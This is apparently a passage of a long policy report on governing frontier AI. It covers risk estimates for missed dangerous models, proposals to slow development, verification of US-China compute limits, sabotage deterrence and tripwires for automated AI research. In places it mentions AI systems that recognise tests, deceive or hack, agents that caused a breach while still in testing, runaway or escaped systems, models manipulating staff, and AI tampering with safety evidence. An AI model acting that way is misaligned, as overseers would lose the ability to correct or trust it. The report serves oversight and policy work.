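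The calculation's main assumption is that models are independent, so a mistake about one doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. In practice, a few companies train most frontier models by similar methods, and evaluators may use similar tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests have a flaw that hides every dangerous model, and that otherwise they catch them all. The tests still catch 90% of dangerous models on average, but the five-year chance of at least one miss falls to about 6%, because the misses come in clusters. This lowers the risk when a single miss is fatal. It helps much less with ordinary harms, because the average number of misses stays the same.

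Other assumptions may matter more. The calculation counts every missed model as a disaster, which overstates the risk, and leaves out harm before release, which understates it. It holds the 1% and the 90% constant, but both could worsen as models approach superintelligence, since a model able to do irreversible damage may also be better at recognising a test. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the five-year risk would be 39%.

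The conclusion changes a great deal if officials can recall a model. If tests catch 90% of dangerous models and officials withdraw nine out of ten of the rest before the damage becomes permanent, the five-year risk falls from 9.5% to about 1%, the same improvement as raising the catch rate to 99%. The regulator can also study each miss and improve its tests. Recall is realistic for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as Fable 5 did, but not once there are copies elsewhere.

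### Six months between reports

Anthropic's proposed law would require a risk report at least every six months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.8 between reports. A company whose best model could do ten-hour tasks at one report would have a model that could do 28-hour tasks by the next. At the same rate, task length would grow by a factor of 4 over the eight months between the first reports of elixir deaths and the 1938 law, and by a factor of about 90 over the 26 months between the first 737 MAX crash and the 2020 law.

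These factors are less reliable than they look. They rely on time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks and can depend heavily on how testers score cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also depend on the doubling time. If it were seven months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 between reports. A model that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous, since a dangerous ability may appear suddenly or not at all. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

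Legislation would fall behind even at the slower rate. In June, Amodei worried that governments' early measures were already at least a year behind AI. More frequent reports would help officials notice a change, but officials would also need the authority to act on it without waiting for Congress.

### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think comparisons like this measure the wrong kind of progress. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes better AI methods from the products people build with them and from the adoption of those products. They expect most benefits and harms to come from deployment, which takes much longer than technical progress. American factories, for example, took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity,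 because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could safely expand road trials only a little at a time. Even where adoption looks fast, people may use the technology little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2026 interview, Mounk and Narayanan's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades.

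On this view, regulators would have time to learn. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers and other new curbs on trading. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early. They consider deception an important engineering problem, and think AI will help people detect it.

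The Hugging Face breach is hard to fit into this account. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they did the damage, and nobody had adopted them or trusted them with an important job. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an escaped AI system.

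Their case against heavy restrictions therefore depends more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people who report flaws. They could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not AI helped plan it. Software that finds security holes far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and defenders have made it one of their main tools.

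Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to powerful AI would gain only a few months, because models with public weights are not far behind the best private ones. To gain more time, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls over what people may publish. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail all at once and leave society unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, but they admit that this needs money and coordination, and that the federal government has done little so far.

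In the example above, resilience would act like a better recall because it would make more failures survivable. It would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived. But defenders might not keep up with an AI system far more capable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people working with AI will remain about as capable as AI alone, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. If they are wrong, defenders would need equally capable AI that they could trust. Resilience can also conflict with control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-source AI partly because it spreads power, and they accept that this could risk releasing a superintelligence that nobody controls.

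Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the calculation. In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they argue that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. The 1% in the example might then stand for a 90% chance that no model is ever dangerous beyond recovery and a 10% chance that one in ten is. If tests catch 90% of dangerous models, the five-year risk is about 6% averaged across both possibilities, but 63% if the worry is correct. A government would then have a strong reason to find out which is true before allowing many more models.

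Narayanan makes one large exception to his framework. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, he says it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In a note that September, he argued that recursive self-improvement wasn't close, because companies had handed most coding to AI without a large increase in useful software, and people still did the work that is hard to specify as a task. He thinks the continued need for human work helps people stay in control, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than a compute threshold. Amodei, who expects much faster progress, wants to limit the same process.

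### Proposals to slow development

Employees of the leading companies raised the subject first. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed the open letter printed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but not to slow anything down yet.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach showed what could go wrong. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such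 agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something useful to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment.

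According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), better testing and "operational excellence". Operational excellence might have prevented some of the year's break-ins during tests. Interpretability could become essential if models' written reasoning gets harder to trust.

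In the illustrative calculation, delay helps only if people use the extra time well. Halving the number of new models to ten a year would cut the five-year risk from 9.5% to about 5%, but the cumulative risk would still reach 9.5% after ten years. If two years of research raised the tests' catch rate to 99%, the risk over the following five years would be about 1%. Congress took just over two years to act after the first 737 MAX crash, so a two-year delay might also give legislators time to catch up.

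The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's plan within 48 hours. Within another day, Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and other large benefits, but they want the government to prepare now with measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

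Even when company leaders agree, they still have a reason to keep racing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. She says testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. For a voluntary slowdown to last, companies would have to choose caution in many similar decisions.

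In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, tests with audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI more generally. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

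Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that it is enough. He says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and that audits will achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it can't. This last complaint matters more for a plan to gain one or two years, because a company that hasn't said in advance what would make it stop can easily decide that it has learned enough when the time is up.

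## Whether limits could be verified and enforced between states

Amodei's plan for slowing AI ends with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other to comply, so each would need a way to verify the other's compliance.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could verify such an agreement. They think verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough to let inspectors in, but they say most of the methods need years of development. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds 28 ways to check or support limits on research. Aaron Scher is the lead author of the draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate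 the difficulties.

### Chips and data centres

Inspectors would do better to track chips than to search for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would record new chips at the factory, count existing ones where they are, and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it.

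Servers in known places could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner would reveal only the chip's rough location. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

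Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s would take two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the world had ten million such chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could in principle reach the limit in under three hours. In a year, they could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even 1,000 hidden chips could reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, three times the EU's threshold.

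A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies have been using data centres in Southeast Asia to rent Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally buy, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, and Washington tightened its rules on this in November. China is also building its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as to the Taiwanese ones that supply Nvidia.

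### What the chips are doing

A data centre's owner could record every job the chips perform, and inspectors could check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 97% of them, about 216,000 would remain, too few for a run of 10^24 FLOP. But two such centres working together would have enough, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across sites and months.

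One promising method relies on the difference between training a model and using it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only a very low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The owner could still serve customers but would find it hard to combine the group with others for a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

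| Method | What inspectors check | How a state might cheat | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring factories and sales | How many chips exist, what they can do and who has them | Hidden production, smuggling | Needs cooperation from a few companies | Chip designs, customer lists |
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips stay put | Undeclared sites | Ready, given access | Size and layout of the site |
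| Chips that report their location | Reply times | Stealing the chip's key | Needs chips that resist tampering | Approximate location |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the results match the records | False or incomplete records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if security fails |
| Measuring power use and similar signals | Patterns typical of training | Making training look like ordinary use | Hard to make reliable against a state | Little |
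| Limiting connections between chips | The capacity of the links | Hidden links, training that needs less communication | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Very little |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip's memory matches the declared job | Breaking the seal | In 2024, under two years' work for one design | Little, if the processor is secure |
| Reviewing training code and data | New methods, forbidden data | Submitting false material | Code review is closer than proof of which data was used | Trade secrets, unless software does the review |
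| Monitoring how people use models | Signs of forbidden research | Disguising the questions | Companies do it already but can't easily prove it to outsiders | Users' private conversations |
| Allowing only approved models | Which model is running | Disguising a forbidden model | Not ready | Which models the owner uses |
| Testing models in a sealed system | Abilities, and whether it is the model in use | Substituting a weaker model | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against states | The model's abilities |

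Two further ideas in Scher and Thiergart's report depend on AI, so an inspector would be relying on the kind of system that the agreement was meant to control. A model that both governments trusted could inspect secret material and report only whether it broke the rules. Developers could also train their models to refuse to help break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought this second idea was probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years' work, but that it could be as hard as alignment in general for much more capable models.

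### Research

Research is harder to monitor than computing because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without declaring them. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

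Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do advanced AI research, so insiders are one of the best sources of information about violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants' families.

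| Method | What inspectors look for | How a state might cheat | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Reports of secret projects | Small, closely watched teams | Ready | Usually few |
| Intelligence gathering | Hiring, chip rentals, messages, publications | Cover stories, strict secrecy | In use | Potentially anything |
| Interviews and lie detectors | Contradictions, signs of deception | Coaching witnesses | Interviews ready, lie detectors unreliable | Unrelated research |
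| International search warrants | Files, computers, hidden sites | Delay, moving evidence | Needs a new legal arrangement | Military and commercial secrets |
| Sting operations | People willing to join or supply a secret project | Using only trusted insiders | Police methods exist | Few, but they could entrap people |
| Resident auditors, monitored devices, secure offices | Daily work at declared laboratories | Doing the work elsewhere | Familiar from nuclear plants and classified work | Nearly everything staff do |
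| AI review of code | New training methods | Withholding code, fooling the reviewer | Needs development | Only flagged findings, if it works |
| Registration of plans, review before publication | Forbidden projects and results | Mislabelling the work | Similar systems exist in medicine and nuclear research | Unpublished ideas |
| Records and signed statements | Inconsistencies between accounts | Forgery, collusion | Ready but weak | Internal documents |
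| Monitoring chip-design software | Who is designing which chips | Using unmonitored software | Needs cooperation from a few companies | Chip designs |
| Testing models for unexplained gains | Improvement without a declared cause | Hiding the model or its abilities | Existing tests are unreliable | The model's abilities |

Other measures would mainly prevent violations. Leaders could tell officials to report secret projects, even those ordered by a superior. Governments could train researchers in the rules, protect algorithms and data from theft, and stop companies from developing or releasing models that can do AI research. One version of this last measure would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data.

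The verification methods that are ready now depend heavily on people, which is a serious problem if AI takes over AI research. A secret project today needs chips and experts, and the experts may talk. Once models can do the research, it may need only the chips and a few loyal officials. Whistleblowers and interviews would then be much less useful, and governments would have to rely on chip monitoring, which isn't ready. Inspectors wouldn't need to protect the privacy of model copies, but they would still have to find them.

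Scher also warns that governments could use these methods for political repression. A system that scans researchers' messages for new algorithms can just as easily scan them for criticism of the government. Automated review that passes only suspected violations to a human would reduce the danger, as long as nobody secretly changed what it was looking for.

### How quickly a compute cap loses value

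If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a training run at a fixed compute limit can achieve what would have taken *g*^*t* times as much compute at the start. The table shows this effect over three years for the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a run at the fixed cap after three years | Cap that would cancel the gain | Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower cap |
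|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | About 27 days |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | Just over 3 days |
| 16 times | 4,096 times as much | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | About 4 hours |

At the highest rate, after three years a single H100 could exceed the lowered cap in less than three days. The draft treaty tries to slow this erosion by restricting research, but the restrictions probably won't be fully effective.

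The true rate of algorithmic progress is unknown. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.8 times, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. After three years, a training run at a fixed compute cap could match one that would have needed 6 to almost 150 times as much compute at the start. Higher rates become plausible if the estimate includes everything that makes an existing model easier to match, such as better data and training on a stronger model's answers.

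A treaty would also change the rate of progress. Some of the most important innovations help large training runs more than small ones, so they might help less under a low cap. Researchers would also find it harder to learn which ideas work at scale. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If the yearly gain fell to 1.2 times, a run at the cap would be worth only 1.7 times as much after three years.

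How long a treaty can last depends on these differences. The draft's cap would lose 99% of its force in almost eight years if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but in 20 months if it grew by a factor of 16. Negotiators would be safer planning for the faster rates, because they can raise a cap that turns out to be too low but can't recall a model trained under one that was too high.

### The arms-control record

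In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mining onwards. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

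A treaty that froze AI today would create a similar problem, since it would preserve whatever lead the United States has. China could reasonably ask why it should accept inspectors in order to remain second. The draft treaty is more balanced than Baruch's plan, because both countries could keep their existing models and each would have a veto. But the veto makes the treaty easier for China to sign and harder to enforce against either country.

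Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only what a government declares. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at the same complex they had been visiting. The agency then sought wider powers, including access to undeclared sites. The opposite mistake came in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had.

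Hidden data centres would pose the same problem as Iraq's hidden enrichment, and inspectors looking for them would have less evidence. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can find on a cloth wiped across a wall, but a training run leaves no such trace, and its operators can delete the files.

The inspectors were more successful in North Korea. In 1992 they analysed samples and found that the results didn't match the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites, and eventually left the treaty and built a bomb. Other governments knew about the violation but weren't willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. The consequences of punishing the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty would be much worse.

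The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In AI research, as in biology, permitted and forbidden work use the same skills and equipment. The Soviet case supports paying whistleblowers, but it also shows that a huge programme can run for 17 years before an effective whistleblower comes forward.

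The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made these chemicals, substitutes were available, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change. The original agreement required only a partial cut, but members later agreed to a complete phase-out.

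The AI chip industry is even more concentrated than the industry that made ozone-depleting chemicals, and members of an AI treaty could use the same kind of trade restrictions as the Montreal Protocol. Governments that wanted a falling compute cap could also learn from how the Protocol tightened over time. But specialised AI is only a partial substitute for more capable general systems, and secretly making refrigerants gave a country no military advantage. Cheating on the Protocol could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

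Chips have some of the features that made the Montreal Protocol work, while algorithms are more like the pathogens covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty limited to chips would be easier to verify, but it would control less and less as algorithms improved.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that doesn't require a treaty. If one country is about to build an AI that would give it control over the others, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, because they will lose their independence if it succeeds and may die with everyone else if it loses control of the system. They could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move on to open attacks and finally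 bomb the data centres. A government that expects these attacks has little reason to start the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They argue that it already exists to some extent, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Unlike a treaty, it doesn't depend on trust or on the consent of the country being deterred.

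Rivals would first have to know what was happening. The strategy relies on AI companies being poorly protected against foreign spies, and on countries being willing to accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But the decisive work might take place on ordinary-looking chips inside an ordinary company, where it could be hard to detect. Even OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and a foreign spy would probably have understood even less.

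Setting red lines is harder, because AI can take over research gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to concentrate on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research by itself and improves much faster. This is a sensible place for a line, but there is no agreed way to measure it. If a company's models do 90% of the research and people approve the rest, one government might regard the models as a product and another might regard them as an emergency. Drawing the line too early would invite attacks on harmless projects, and drawing it too late might leave only days to act.

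A strike on another nuclear power's data centre could also start a war. Under the strategy, governments would agree in advance on the steps of escalation, so that a limited attack on an AI project isn't mistaken for the start of a general one. They would also build data centres far from cities. These precautions would help, but a government that expected sabotage would also have reason to bury its computers, spread them out and keep its progress secret. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its efforts into the secret programme that inspectors missed.

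Accidents could make this more dangerous. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by runaway AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. If both sides had threatened sabotage, each would have good reason to assume the break-in was deliberate.

The threat of sabotage might deter a government from ordering a bid for dominance. It would do much less to prevent a company from losing control of a system by mistake, because nobody would have chosen to take that risk. Deterrence by sabotage also requires most of the information needed to enforce a treaty. Governments that could reliably detect the projects they want to prevent might as well agree to ban them and keep sabotage as the penalty.

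Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become more openly worried about control. He wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, sabotage would have to stop every attempt by any country to build such a system.

### Where the US–China talks stand

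The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI or to inspect each other's projects. They held their first formal AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit later that week to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the next session would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

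The channel could be useful if the two sides decide what to report. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 described three aims for the November dialogue. The governments would define serious risk and severe loss of control. They would also agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report them. Finally, China wanted more countries to have a say. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) gives the official position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty run by two countries.

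In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This aim is modest but sensible. Common tests would make it easier to agree on a red line later, and much of the work could be done without revealing a model's weights.

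Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The promise is broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. It would also be very hard to verify, because a military could remove the human step by changing its software.

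The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or narrow, but not if they include international inspectors with real powers.

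UDN reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed another session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 24 November 2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. WPXI's 1 December account of relations between the two countries mentions no result from the session.

Military contacts have also increased. Defence officials from both countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree. These talks aren't mainly about AI, but the contacts could matter if an escaped system damaged a military network.

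Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Relations have worsened since then. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using limits on chips and rented computing power to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami later in December, before their countries' trade truce expires in January, and it will be difficult to discuss AI limits without discussing the chip restrictions. Those restrictions may slow China's progress for now, but they also encourage it to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors have never seen.

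## Combining product rules with security controls

Governments already treat civil nuclear power as both a product and a security threat, with different organisations responsible for each aspect. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. It sets the limit on meltdown risk that Tegmark cited. It also requires emergency plans for the plant and the surrounding area before it grants a licence, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

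The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't turn civil nuclear material into weapons. In countries that have promised not to build a bomb, its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one weapon, and to do so within a month if the plutonium could go into a bomb with little further work. The agency also publishes safety standards, but it can't close a dangerous plant.

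Neither organisation could do the other's job. Stricter IAEA inspections would not have prevented the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, because the inspections check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, and Japan had diverted none. North Korea made the plutonium for its bombs in a small reactor at Yongbyon, and a perfect safety record there would not have stopped it.

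In an AI version, a national regulator would license training runs and releases, while international inspectors would track chips and look for undeclared runs. The inspectors would use the regulator's permits to check which runs were authorized, and chip records to find developers who had never applied for a permit. The regulator and inspectors would sometimes disagree about what to keep secret, but nuclear regulators have a workable compromise. The NRC publishes most of its licensing documents but withholds the plans for guarding the plants. An AI regulator could similarly publish test results but withhold the details of a working attack.

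The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because a model could become a security threat in the middle of an approved training run, whereas a reactor that passes its safety review doesn't become a bomb a few months later. If a model did become a threat, the product regulator would probably be the first to know, and it would need a way to bring in stronger controls.

### Who declares that the danger has changed

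Amodei would start with his aviation-style rules and add stronger controls only if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threatened humanity as well as public safety. He doesn't describe those controls. His only example of what might call for them is a severe biological risk, which could be harder to manage than hacking because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders.

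Some of his security controls would start immediately. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members, denies them to adversaries, and admits other countries once they meet its standards. He would postpone tougher control of the coalition's own companies.

Amodei has a good reason to wait, since rules written too early may miss the real danger. But he doesn't say what measurement would show that the time had come, or who would announce it. The leading company would have the best information but also the most to lose. A president can act within a day, but Trump dismisses the danger, and another president might declare an emergency to punish a company. Congress could take months, and an international council in which China and the United States each had a veto might never agree.

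The law could make this easier with a tripwire, a rule that separates measurement from the political decision. If independent evaluators reported that a model had reached a level set in advance, stricter rules would begin automatically for a short period. Officials would then have to decide in public whether to extend them, so a government could no longer avoid the decision by staying silent.

### One tripwire from start to finish

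Automation of AI research is a good candidate for a tripwire because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an unusually specific definition. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

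Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much compute and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, together equivalent to 9 times as much compute. A year at double speed would be equivalent to 81 times as much compute. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because doubling research effort rarely doubles the progress made.

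An evaluator couldn't wait a year to find out. After three months, the gain would be about 1.7 times at the normal pace and 3 times at the doubled pace, a difference that careful measurement might detect. After one month, the figures would be 1.2 and 1.4. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a difference this small would be easy to miss. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds, which are easier to measure, could trigger milder precautions.

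The next step is to notify officials. Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out procedures for a hypothetical AGI project run by the US government, and many of them could apply to companies. Technical staff would report every quarter, and also whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities or "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set multiple. If the multiple were two, compute growth would trigger a report about every four months at Anthropic's normal pace and every two months at double that pace. These reports would therefore become more frequent as research sped up, unlike reports on a fixed timetable. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, so that officials had time to prepare.

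Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse models this route on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could immediately but temporarily stop a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. These limits would allow a saboteur to abuse the power only briefly.

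Stopping one run would not be enough for this tripwire, because AI systems elsewhere in the company could continue the research. A statutory halt should suspend their work on new models too. It could leave existing products on sale, which would avoid disrupting customers and give the company less reason to resist. A 30-day limit would allow time for a review without letting officials halt the work indefinitely.

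During the halt, the company would prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it can safely continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of a board of technical experts to approve it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry suggest what the case should cover once AI research is automated. The company should show that foreign states are unlikely to steal the model, that even its chief executive couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody has given it dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the safety research and may be able to tamper with the evidence. The reviewers should therefore repeat the most important tests themselves.

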